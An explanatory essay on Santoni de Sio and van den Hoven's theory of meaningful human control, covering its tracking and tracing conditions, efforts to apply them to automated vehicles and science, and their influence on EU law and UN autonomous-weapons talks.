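# Filippo Santoni de Sio's account of meaningful human control: its influence and its critics

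## The two conditions and the case for them

Meaningful human control is the kind of control over an autonomous system that keeps humans morally responsible for what it does. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers of technology at Delft University of Technology, turned the phrase into a theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They argued that a system is under such control only if it meets two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the relevant facts. The tracing condition requires that at least one human who designs or uses the system can understand its capabilities and effects, and their own responsibility for it.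 Van den Hoven conceived the approach and wrote the part on tracking and some of the part on tracing; Santoni de Sio developed the concept and led the writing. They began with weapons but wanted a theory that would also fit self-driving cars and care robots.

The phrase is five years older than the theory, and many people use it with neither condition in mind.

### What the weapons debate lacked

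*Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons policy, put the phrase "meaningful human control" into circulation. The British government had promised that humans would always control the operation of weapons, but its own military doctrine described an aircraft that fires based on its sensors alone as "only a small technical step" away. Article 36 replied that merely setting a mission's parameters does not give a human enough control. It wanted three things for every individual attack: adequate information about the target, the context and the weapon's effects; a positive action by a human operator to start the attack; and accountability for the people who assess the information and carry out the attack.

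Several states adopted the term but did not agree on its meaning. The International Committee of the Red Cross found at a 2014 expert meeting that participants recognised the importance of human control over targeting, but that there was "less clarity" about what would make it meaningful. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, warned that without a definition the term could become "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". They proposed three components: informed and conscious decisions by operators, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and proper design, testing and training.

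So the debate had criteria, but no account of why these and not others, and hence no way to settle disputes between them. The legal scholar Roorda held that commanders keep control if they follow NATO's existing targeting procedures, even when no human takes part in the attack itself. Others, among them the philosopher Peter Asaro, insisted on a human decision close in time to each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought nobody could say which side was right, or what lawmakers and engineers should do, without first saying what the control is for.

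Their answer is that human control matters for responsibility. A responsibility gap occurs when a system causes harm and no human meets the conditions for being responsible. A legislature cannot close the gap just by naming someone to answer for whatever the machine does. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, a handbook chapter that both Delft authors co-wrote, explain that the law cannot stipulate that a person is in control merely because it would be convenient to have someone to hold to account. The person has to be in control by some independent standard, which a theory of meaningful human control is supposed to supply.

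### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took their standard from the philosophy of free will. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have ordinary causes, perhaps deterministic ones. Compatibilists can therefore ask what sort of causal process leads to an action. If responsibility instead depended on a special human power to escape causation, handing any decision to a machine might by itself destroy responsibility for it.

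John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave an influential answer in 1998, which they called guidance control. A person has guidance control over an action when it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is the person's own. "Mechanism" here means the process of deciding, whatever it consists of. It responds to reasons if, over a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, a person using it would recognise a strong reason to act otherwise and behave differently as a result. An agoraphobic who sees someone in danger in the street may fully accept that they ought to help, yet be unable to go outside because of the phobia. Ownership fails in other cases, such as brainwashing, where behaviour may respond to reasons but the process behind it is someone else's work. Fischer and Ravizza hold that, to own a mechanism, a person must see that their decisions have effects in the world and that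 others may react to them morally because of those effects, and must base both views on appropriate evidence.

Fischer and Ravizza were thinking mainly of what goes on inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven widened the mechanism to include machines, drawing on a school in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind which holds that human thinking extends into the body and the surroundings. If a commander acts through a drone, then the drone, its software, its interface and its crew are all part of the process by which the commander acts, and one can ask about this whole process what Fischer and Ravizza asked about a mind. The argument for the extension is brief, though everything later in the account depends on it. The extension is arguably less daring than it sounds, because one can accept that people act through tools, and that a tool can put a person's reasons into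 effect well or badly, without believing that a drone is literally part of anyone's mind.

### Tracking

Santoni de Sio's account turns responsiveness to reasons into the tracking condition, which requires a decision-making system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to "the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and hardware separate a human being from the final effects. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain more simply that a system tracks a reason if it would behave differently were the reason different.

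The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick wanted to explain why a true and well-founded belief can still fall short of knowledge. Suppose a viewer leaves a Wimbledon final just as Federer is about to win, returns to see a match point, and switches off the television, sure of the result. Rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing last year's final, which Federer also won. Play then resumes and Federer wins. The viewer's belief is true, but they would have held it even if Federer had lost. Nozick therefore requires, in addition to true belief, that the person would not believe the claim if it were false and would believe it if it were true.

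Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply these tests to a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Their version of the tests runs as follows:

1. When the system is shown a wolf, it answers "wolf".
2. If it were shown an animal that is not a wolf, in any of a great variety of settings, it would not answer "wolf".
3. If it were shown a wolf, in any of a great variety of settings, it would answer "wolf".

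The classifier passes the first test every time on photographs in which every wolf stands in snow and no husky does. It fails the second because it labels a husky in snow a wolf, and it fails the third because it labels a wolf on grass a husky. A perfect score on the original photographs would not have revealed these failures, because snow and wolves always appeared together in them.

The 2018 paper describes the classifier as always right on new pictures, which simplifies the original experiment. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 hand-picked images and showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students. Two predictions were wrong, one for a wolf without snow and one for a husky with snow. Even so, ten students trusted the classifier, and only twelve mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw which parts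 of each image had driven the prediction, three still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The actual experiment supports the 2018 paper's point better than the simplified version does, because the students could see the errors and more than half of them still missed the cause, despite their technical training.

An error about huskies is purely factual, but tracking also has a moral side. Suppose a commander will not attack a site where children are present. The weapon system must correctly detect whether children are there, and its behaviour must then follow the commander's reason for holding back. If the people at the site turned out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander's reasons might change, and the system's behaviour would have to change with them.

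Whether a device tracks the facts can also depend on who is using it. The authors imagine a cockpit gauge that always shows ten per cent more fuel than the tank holds. The gauge tracks the fuel perfectly well for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew that hasn't been told. Tracking also doesn't have to be perfect. Many machine-learning systems work with probabilities, and the authors accept that people may have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose.

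### Tracing

Ownership becomes the tracing condition. It requires at least one human, somewhere in the design history or the use of the system, who meets both of these sub-conditions:

- (a) they understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world;
- (b) they understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them because of those effects and because of the role they occupy.

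The same person has to satisfy both (a) and (b), and the argument for this requirement uses a case about programmers and commanders. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), a later restatement by engineers and philosophers, combines the two conditions into a single demand that someone who builds or works with the system properly understand it, both morally and technically.

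Philosophers already applied the idea of tracing to people who cannot control themselves when they do harm. A drunk driver who causes a crash may be incapable of driving better at that moment. We still blame them because, while sober, they chose to drink knowing that they would drive. Their responsibility for the crash traces back to that choice. If somebody had secretly drugged the driver's tea instead, responsibility would trace back to that person.

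In the drunk driver's case, the same person makes the earlier choice and causes the later harm. For machines, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven needed a case in which responsibility is traced across more than one person, and they found it in aviation. Modern airliners carry collision avoidance systems that can steer the aircraft out of danger. In a split-second emergency, pilots defer to the system by default, but they can override it, for instance when the pilot of the other aircraft is plainly overriding theirs. A pilot who finds that the system leaves no way to avoid a collision may have no real choice at that moment. But pilots have a duty to check beforehand, or have others check for them, that the equipment will let them do what they ought to do. If the pilot could have checked and did not, responsibility traces back to that omission.

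Pilots cannot inspect everything, so they rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors. If one of these failed in their part, or the designers never properly understood their own system, responsibility traces further back to them. On Santoni de Sio's account, whoever builds such a system therefore has an obligation not to make the user's check impossible or unduly difficult.

Tracing therefore helps to prevent accidents as well as to find someone to blame after them. If the condition holds, someone could foresee the harm and knew they would have to answer for it, so they had both the means and a motive to prevent it.

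### Why a human in the loop is not enough

A common safeguard for automated systems is to keep a human "in the loop", meaning that a person approves or triggers what the machine does. The campaign group Article 36 (2014) observed that a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on, with no other information, does not exercise meaningful control. The 2018 paper repeats this observation, and its two conditions explain it. Every shot depends on the person at the button, but the shots would be the same whatever moral reasons there were for holding fire, so the person's presence does not help to satisfy the tracking condition. And because they cannot tell what the weapon is doing or why, they cannot be the person whom the tracing condition requires.

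If control consists in the right connection between human reasons and a system's behaviour, people can also have it from a distance in space or time. This is perhaps the best argument for the account. Horowitz and Scharre mention a fighter pilot who relies entirely on sensors and computers to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range, and who in their view still has meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven go further and argue that the reasons a system tracks may belong to designers, programmers or legislators rather than its operator. A self-driving car that keeps to the speed limit when its passenger wants to go faster is still responding to human reasons, those of the public authority that made the traffic rules.

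This lets Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judge the dispute between Roorda and Asaro, and they fully agree with neither. They argue against Asaro that a human decision immediately before each attack is not necessary in principle, and against Roorda that following the present procedures is not enough, because procedures do not guarantee understanding. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to weigh before deploying an autonomous weapon, including whether it could comply with the law in that particular battlespace, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could switch it off at once. An official duty to consider all this does not give anyone the capacity to do it. On the weapons of 2018, they side with the critics and hold that a robot that starts attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful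 human control.

Meaningful human control also matters outside war. That same year, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after the automation failed to brake in time and the human operator failed to intervene. Abbink and colleagues recount that the trial found only the operator liable, although the US transport safety board named the company's weak safety culture as a key cause. Someone who equates control with having a person in the loop will look first at the operator. The tracing condition also requires asking whether people in that role could reasonably do what the company expected of them, and who was in a position to know that they could not.

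On this view, control belongs to a whole arrangement of people and machines, so it can be improved in several places. Engineers can make the machine more responsive. Planners can change its surroundings. For example, a car that cannot safely deal with cyclists and pedestrians might still be under control in a separate lane where it never meets them. Institutions can also change, through training, licensing and liability rules. For assisted cruise control, Santoni de Sio and his colleagues want psychological research into when drivers are able and motivated to take over in practice, so that nobody assigns them a task they will predictably fail.

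### The limits the authors set

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present the two conditions as necessary but do not claim that they are jointly sufficient. The conditions are also less demanding in one respect than those of some rival accounts, because the machine only has to respond to the reasons that matter in its context and does not need a general capacity for moral understanding.

Control does not make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state that their account offers no safeguard against evil controllers, and they accept that a weapon used deliberately for an unlawful attack can meet both conditions. Similarly, we hold a murderer responsible for a stabbing because the murderer was in control of the knife.

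*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the two conditions to scientific research, notes that the original account leaves open whether control comes in degrees. The 2018 wording supports both readings, since it describes systems as either under meaningful human control or not, but also describes designers as able to "enhance" that control.

The largest gap in the account is deliberate. The definition of tracking requires that the reasons be human, but does not specify whose reasons count or which ones. People have to settle both case by case, looking at the system, the chain of command and the circumstances. Baum and colleagues remark that the substance of meaningful control depends on the answer, and Santoni de Sio later helped devise a scale of proximal and distal reasons to make the choice more orderly. The 2018 paper partly answers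 this for self-driving cars by suggesting that they should follow all the official traffic rules and some of the unwritten conventions of the road, but probably not one driver's idiosyncratic reading of them. Which conventions to include is a question about values, so two engineers who both accept the tracking condition could still disagree about whether the same car meets it.

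## Can the conditions be built and measured?

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans, but it doesn't specify what to measure or what counts as failure. An engineer can test whether a car stops within a set distance from a given speed because that requirement specifies both. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues list several questions facing anyone trying to build a system that meets Santoni de Sio's conditions. Who is the relevant human in a given situation? How should an AI system recognise a moral reason, and does every such system need a moral sense of its own? Does the tracing condition require the machine to check whether its user understands it, or would rules about who may use the machine be enough?

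Supporters of the account, as well as critics, complain that it is hard to apply. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, consider meaningful human control vital, but they call it more a philosophy of control than a theory anyone can act on, and they find no consensus on how to apply it. Santoni de Sio himself accepted that if it stays vague which reasons are "relevant", designers may pick them arbitrarily. The account needs to be operationalised, meaning turned into requirements that people can design for, test or measure. Most attempts so far concern design.

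### A scale of reasons

With Giulio Mecacci, Santoni de Sio worked out a scale of reasons for dual-mode vehicles, cars that drive themselves some of the time and are driven by a person the rest. Suppose such a car steers right. The driver wants to leave the motorway to get home, and she wants to get home early to be rested for work. Each of these reasons explains the turn. The intention to steer right is proximal because it is close to the action and does not break down into simpler reasons. The plan to be rested for work is distal, and it affects the steering only through the simpler reasons in between. A reason's place on the scale depends on its order among the reasons, not on the absolute delay before the action. Someone on Earth who steers a rover around a crater on Mars therefore acts on a proximal reason, even if the command takes 14 minutes to arrive.

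The scale draws on traffic psychology. In 1985 John Michon divided driving into strategic planning (where to go), tactical manoeuvring (when to overtake) and operational control (steering and braking). Michon's levels describe one driver's task, while the scale also includes the rules of regulators and the norms of a society, so it covers people who never operate the car. Later studies use the levels and the scale together. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) hold that a car meets the tracking condition when its behaviour fits people's moral, strategic, tactical and operational reasons, from respecting regulations to turning the wheel.

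The scale helps to explain a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a lorry crossing its path. The car responded well enough to proximal reasons, since it would have stopped if the driver had braked in time. But he also wanted to arrive safely, and the car did nothing to help with that once he had stopped supervising it. It could have slowed down and pulled over when he ignored its warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes mean more human control. Baum and colleagues find the same asymmetry in AI agents, systems that carry out many steps towards a goal with little supervision. These agents can track proximal reasons flawlessly and still fail to track distal ones.

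Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also sketched a rule that an engineer could program, under which the car responds to the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In their example, John wants to drive past an accident, but his car overrides him and pulls over because the duty to help is more distal than his plan to get home. The rule is clear enough to test, but a more distal reason is not always more important. Taken literally, the rule would stop a driver from pausing to enjoy a view whenever that made her late. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer it only as an illustration and accept that other rules could leave drivers more freedom. The scale gives engineers a way to list and order reasons, but someone still has to decide which should take priority.

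The machine itself does not have to understand the reasons, since people, roads and institutions can make the system respond to them. A kerb, for example, serves pedestrians' reasons by keeping cars off the pavement, though it cannot recognise those reasons.

### Four properties to design for

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, including van den Hoven, looked for properties that a design team could aim for. They worked through two examples, an automated car and software that scores job applicants' video interviews.

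They start with a "moral operational design domain". Carmakers already use "operational design domain" for the road, weather and traffic conditions in which the automation can work. The moral version adds what the system ought to do. A team would study past cases, hold interviews and workshops with the people affected, and write down which moral reasons apply. It would then restrict the machine, for example by geofencing, which keeps a vehicle inside a mapped area, or with software like that used to stop pilots from exceeding an aircraft's safe limits. These restrictions support tracking, and the written domain supports tracing because it sets out what people are answerable for. Moral limits are harder to enforce than physical ones, and the group expects the boundary to stay blurred.

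People and machines also need compatible representations of the task and of each other, mainly to support tracking. If the driver believes the car has control while the car's software assigns control to the driver, nobody is in charge. Designers have to decide what each side must represent. A car may need to represent only a pedestrian's position and path, or also their age and intentions. With the hiring software, employers, applicants and the algorithm have to work with the same meaning of a quality such as teamwork. The team would check its assumptions about human behaviour against evidence, and design displays or steering forces that let the driver anticipate the car's next move.

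Another property is that nobody's responsibility should exceed their authority, and nobody's authority should exceed their ability. A driver can have final authority over a car but have lost track of the road, and a manager who approves whatever the hiring software recommends is in much the same position. To avoid this, a team would find out what people can realistically do, warn them early enough to act, train them, and give the machine a safe fallback. The group does not explicitly assign this property to either condition, but it seems to serve both, since people who cannot intervene can neither make the system respond to their reasons nor fairly answer for what it does. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which deals with AI systems that write software, cites this property to support its advice to align accountability with actual control.

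Finally, to support tracing, explicit links should connect the machine's actions to humans who know they are responsible. Anyone making a morally weighty decision should know at the time that they will have to answer for it, and an investigator should be able to trace an outcome back to the decisions behind it. The team would log those decisions and record the value behind each design choice. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that this may be more demanding than the 2018 account, which required understanding but no such records.

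According to Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a system must have each of the four properties to some degree to be under meaningful human control, but having all four may not be enough, so a team using them as a checklist could still not know when it had finished. Determining how much of each property is needed requires a close study of the particular case, and they leave the metrics to each field.

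### From properties to a chain of people

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) is written for industry and government as well as researchers, and concentrates on the people around the machine. The framework's nine principles include the two conditions, the distinction between proximal and distal, and redundancy, a backup in case control fails, which Calvert found missing from the theory. The framework places the user and any remote supervisor closest to the machine; designers, manufacturers and trainers further out; and regulators and society furthest away.

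The framework also specifies how control can improve once a system is in service. Distal updating means that somebody deliberately changes the software, the training or the rules, while proximal updating means that the user or the machine learns from experience. Calvert gives the example of a hospital that uses AI for diagnosis. The hospital would first decide whether doctors, the hospital or the supplier has ultimate responsibility. It would then set the points at which a doctor must approve a diagnosis, have the software raise an alert when its confidence is low, and work with doctors, regulators and patient groups to refine the arrangement.

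The framework is useful for showing who should do what. It is weaker on tracking, which Calvert admits is harder to capture, and it leaves out the technical design tracking would need. Proximal updating also needs more caution than Calvert gives it. A machine that keeps learning may get better at its task while its users' understanding of it goes out of date, which would weaken tracing.

Others have begun applying the tracking condition inside the car. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) bases guidelines for routine driving on the condition, and *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) uses human reasons to evaluate a car's possible paths. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, argues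 that designers need ways to identify the relevant people and quantify their reasons, and that tracking has to hold at every stage, from perception to control. A car whose planner would give a cyclist plenty of room does not track her reasons if its sensors detect her too late. The practical problems remain open, as Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025) concluded in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* after a workshop on deployment and regulation.

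### What drivers feel

Two studies from Delft, the account's home university, compared the theory with people's experience of driving. For the 2024 study, Suryana and colleagues went back to earlier interviews with 103 users of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta, software that steers and brakes but requires constant supervision. They kept 99 interviews after quality checks. An algorithm searched the transcripts for passages where a word for a driving task, such as "brake", appeared close to a word for safety or trust. The researchers then judged from each passage whether the car had done what the driver wanted. Added up over accelerating, braking, lane changing and lane keeping, their counts come to:

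| What the driver reported | Reasons tracked | Reasons not tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusted the car | 22 | 2 |
| Lacked trust | 1 | 9 |

No driver reported feeling unsafe when the car did what they wanted. In 13 passages, though, drivers felt safe even when the car had not done what they wanted, and some explained that they could easily take over.

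This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same passage supplied both the driver's feeling and the evidence about tracking, and people who feel unsafe will naturally describe a car that did something unwelcome. The coding is also narrow. One driver recalled that the car would move into a lane that did not look faster but turned out to be faster ten seconds later. The researchers counted this as a failure to track the driver's reason, although the car went against a proximal expectation while serving the more distal wish to get there sooner. The study also covers only drivers' reasons, so a car that cut off other drivers to please its own would score well.

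The interviews date from 2023 at the latest and are no guide to Tesla's present software. A follow-up, *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025), applied tracing as well as tracking. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes, their method locates failures, such as gaps between what drivers expect and what happens, but does not produce a compliance score.

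In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) recorded what drivers did as well as what they said. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36 and mostly students or academics, used a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. On each run of about 100 seconds, they overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road. The car kept to 50 kilometres an hour and helped to steer. On every automated run, it headed for a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to step in to prevent a crash.

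The experiment compared two ways of sharing steering between driver and automation. Under haptic shared control, both can apply force to the wheel at the same time. Under traded control, the automation disengages when the driver pushes hard enough and re-engages after the driver stops. Participants drove four runs in each mode, in random order, and one without automation. After each automated run, they rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five were based on the properties of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, for example that the driver had sufficient control, that the car understood the driver's intentions, and that the driver felt responsible. The other two concerned safety and trust.

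With shared control, drivers reacted sooner to the failure, kept more time between themselves and a collision, needed less maximum force, and took over more often. But their behaviour was a poor guide to their ratings. The team had predicted 15 relations between a measure of behaviour and a rating, and the data confirmed one. The more the driver and car steered against each other, the less the driver felt understood (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). Another relation was significant but in the opposite direction to the prediction, with later reactions going with a stronger sense of control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014). Fifteen independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level would produce at least one false positive more often than not, even if no relation were real. Of the two significant results, only the one about steering conflict would remain significant after a correction for this. With only 24 participants,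 the study could also have missed real relations.

Neither study measures the two conditions directly. In the simulator, the automation followed a prerecorded path and could not adapt to anybody's intentions, yet participants rated how well it understood them. A manufacturer could probably raise that rating by tuning the steering wheel, without making the car more responsive to reasons. Ratings of responsibility were high in both modes, but the researchers had told participants that they were fully responsible. People can also feel responsible for a crash they could not have prevented. George and colleagues warn that drivers may feel in control when they are not. Suryana claims that operators keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If so, making a car safer could lower drivers' ratings of their own responsibility.

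To test tracking directly, researchers could keep the road the same and vary the drivers' reasons, asking some to hurry and others to give motorcyclists extra room. They could then measure whether the car's path changed to match, and how much of the change the driver made. To test tracing, they would have to find out who understands when the automation fails, and whether the same person knows they will have to answer for it. One such person anywhere among those designing or using the system is enough, and that person may be an engineer at the manufacturer, so a study of drivers alone cannot show that the tracing condition fails.

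### Control in science

The account has also spread to fields unrelated to vehicles. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, the philosopher Emanuele Ratti keeps both conditions but replaces moral reasons with a discipline's standards of good method. A scientific tool meets the tracking condition if it conforms to those standards, and the tracing condition if at least one scientist can use them to explain how it reached its result. The polymerase chain reaction, a routine way of copying DNA, meets both conditions because biologists have benchmarks for every step. A neural network that detects cancer from an irrelevant mark on the scan, the same kind of mistake the husky classifier made, does not.

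Whether a tool passes can depend on what scientists want from it. Some models in cancer genomics are so large that biologists cannot translate them into a mechanism, so they fail the tracking condition if the goal is to explain the disease. The same models can also sort tumours into molecular types, and Ratti argues that scientists keep control when this is the goal, because biologists can check the results against clinical and laboratory measures.

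Ratti also points out that biologists who adopt such models may start to value classification over explanation, because the models classify well and explain badly. The models then meet the field's standards partly because their use has changed those standards. Any measure of tracking faces the same problem. Drivers who come to like whatever their car does would give it a perfect score, so a tester has to specify the relevant reasons before the system can influence them.

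### All or nothing, or a matter of degree

The 2018 account left open whether control comes in degrees. Ratti treats it as a continuum, on which control grows as a tool meets both conditions more fully. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also use the conditions to assess how far control extends, and Suryana regards meaningful human control as a guiding principle for design, not an end-state. But a sentence in the 2018 account implies that better tracking cannot make up for a complete lack of tracing. It says that systems that cannot be traced to a human's understanding and endorsement are not under meaningful human control, "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive they may be". *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) quotes this sentence and applies the tracing condition to ethics research done with AI.

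If control is all or nothing, measuring it requires a cut-off for each condition, justified independently of how well current systems perform. If control comes in degrees, measuring it requires a set of reasons to test, a range of situations to test them in, and weights, since ignoring a child in the road is worse than ignoring a preference for the scenic route. It also requires a way to combine the two conditions. Averaging fails because a system that scores 0.9 out of 1 on tracking and 0 on tracing would get 0.45, which suggests moderate control, while the 2018 sentence implies that there is none. Multiplying the scores, or taking the lower of the two, correctly gives 0.

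Fischer and Ravizza's theory, which underlies the account, already combines the two views. It requires responsiveness over a "sufficiently" broad range of circumstances, so responsiveness is a matter of degree but must reach a threshold. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the threshold of reliability to vary with the purpose. An engineer can therefore compare two designs for the same car and say which responds to more of the reasons that matter without knowing the threshold, but a court deciding whether someone was in control has to judge how much responsiveness that particular use required.

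## Law, policy and control shared among many people

A court can ask how much control someone had only if the law requires some kind of control. EU lawmakers and diplomats in Geneva have been writing such requirements, and both Delft philosophers helped write European advice on the subject. Officials have adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" and ideas close to the theory much more readily than its two conditions.

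### Advice to the European Commission

The account's most direct route into policy was through van den Hoven. According to TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he was the sole rapporteur for the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies' *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018). The group, which advises the President of the European Commission, adopted the principle of meaningful human control and explained it much as the Delft account does: humans should ultimately remain in control "and thus be morally responsible". But it credited the principle to the campaigners at Article 36 and treated the phrase's meaning as unsettled. The statement does not mention tracking or tracing, although it came out in the same year as the theory and van den Hoven worked on both.

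Santoni de Sio was rapporteur for a group of 14 experts who advised the Commission on driverless cars. Their report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), makes 20 recommendations, several of which are close to the tracing condition, though worded differently. Everyone involved with these cars should know their obligations. People who have to justify a car's behaviour should be aware of that duty and able to carry it out, so the system should not be too opaque or unpredictable for them to do so. Another recommendation is closer to tracking. The experts describe traffic rules as a means to safety and ask when a car should be allowed to break one, which amounts to asking when it should respond to the reason behind the rule instead. Santoni de Sio may have supplied some of these ideas, but the joint report does not show who contributed what.

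The evidence from military research is weaker. NATO's research organisation held a workshop on meaningful human control of AI-based systems, which shows that the alliance's scientists knew the phrase, but not necessarily the tracking and tracing conditions. In the Netherlands, Jurriaan van Diggelen and colleagues at the research organisation TNO proposed design methods for teams of soldiers and machines. Their principles are that control should guide every phase of design, that it involves the whole system of people and machines, and that several people exercise it over a long period. The workshop and the design methods both fit the Delft account, but neither tests tracking or tracing.

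### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a binding law, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include software that ranks job applicants. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

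Article 14 does not use the phrase "meaningful human control" or include the tracking and tracing conditions. It requires overseers to understand the system, which closely matches the first half of the tracing condition, but it does not mention the second half, the person's understanding of their own responsibility. Suppose a recruiter knows exactly where a hiring tool goes wrong and can reject its rankings, but believes that only the supplier is responsible for them. The employer could still comply with Article 14, but the tracing condition fails unless someone else involved has both kinds of understanding. Conversely, a designer who understands both the tool and her own responsibility is enough to satisfy the tracing condition, but Article 14 still requires people to oversee the tool effectively during use.

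The two also differ on tracking. Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights by relying on a person who can step in. A person with a stop button helps to meet the tracking condition only if they notice the relevant moral reasons in time.

Van den Hoven's statement could plausibly have influenced the Act through ethics guidelines that another expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019. The Act's preamble refers to those guidelines, and TU Delft had described the statement as a cornerstone for guidelines of that kind. But the account's two conditions could not have reached Article 14 this way, because the statement did not include them.

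### The Geneva drafts

States that belong to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for over a decade. From 2024 to 2026 their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafted elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the use and effects of these weapons within the law.

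Several measures in that draft overlap with the two conditions, although it contains neither the word "meaningful" nor any philosophical theory. States were to use testing and training to make sure that commanders and operators understood what a weapon could and could not do. States also had to ensure that individuals were accountable, since responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". This falls slightly short of the tracing condition, because a person can be accountable without realising it. The people responsible had to give due regard to ethical considerations and be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for instance by limiting its targets, its area of operation and the number of attacks it could make on its own. Such limits can make a weapon respond to human reasons, as the tracking condition requires.

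The experts also argued over whether a weapon's effects had to be "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using it. Human Rights Watch (2026) complained in January that the group had deleted this wording. By August similar wording was back, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) defended it as a way to apply the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. The group dropped it in the final session. According to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean news magazine 한겨레21, delegates from Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "traceable" were unclear, and none of the four requirements is in the final report. The group also dropped the limit on the number of attacks.

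"Traceable" here is easily confused with the tracing condition. A University of Nottingham representative defined traceability for the delegates as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and actions. Keeping such a record is neither necessary nor sufficient for a commander to understand the weapon. The phrase "explainable to those responsible", which also disappeared, was closer to Santoni de Sio's condition.

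Delegates also disagreed about the chair's proposal to replace "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment". In an automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2026), Israel's delegate welcomed the change because the old order suggested that a human must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. The delegate said people could also exercise judgment by designing the weapon, planning a mission and deciding to activate the weapon. The British delegate added that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a lawful attack may need. Portugal and Pakistan were among those who wanted the old order, and 한겨레21 reports that they worried the new one would allow control without human involvement. Panama also preferred the old wording, arguing much as Santoni de Sio does that without human control, it is hard to determine who is legally responsible when a weapon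 breaks the law.

On the last evening, 4 September 2026, the text referred to "control and human judgment". Türkiye's delegate said for the record, according to another United Nations transcript, that these words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. The group adopted its report by consensus that day.

The Delft account supports part of Israel's argument, since under it people can control a weapon through decisions they made long before an attack. But those decisions have to make the weapon respond to human moral reasons, and "control" without "human" could mean any mechanism that regulates the weapon, including its own software. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists an event held alongside the talks on 1 September with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

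The convention's member states met in November to make the next decision. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. But they agreed on 21 November to start developing rules. Experts have two years to draw up a text, and its legal force remains undecided, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Three days before the decision, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) still used the older phrase in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), which urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

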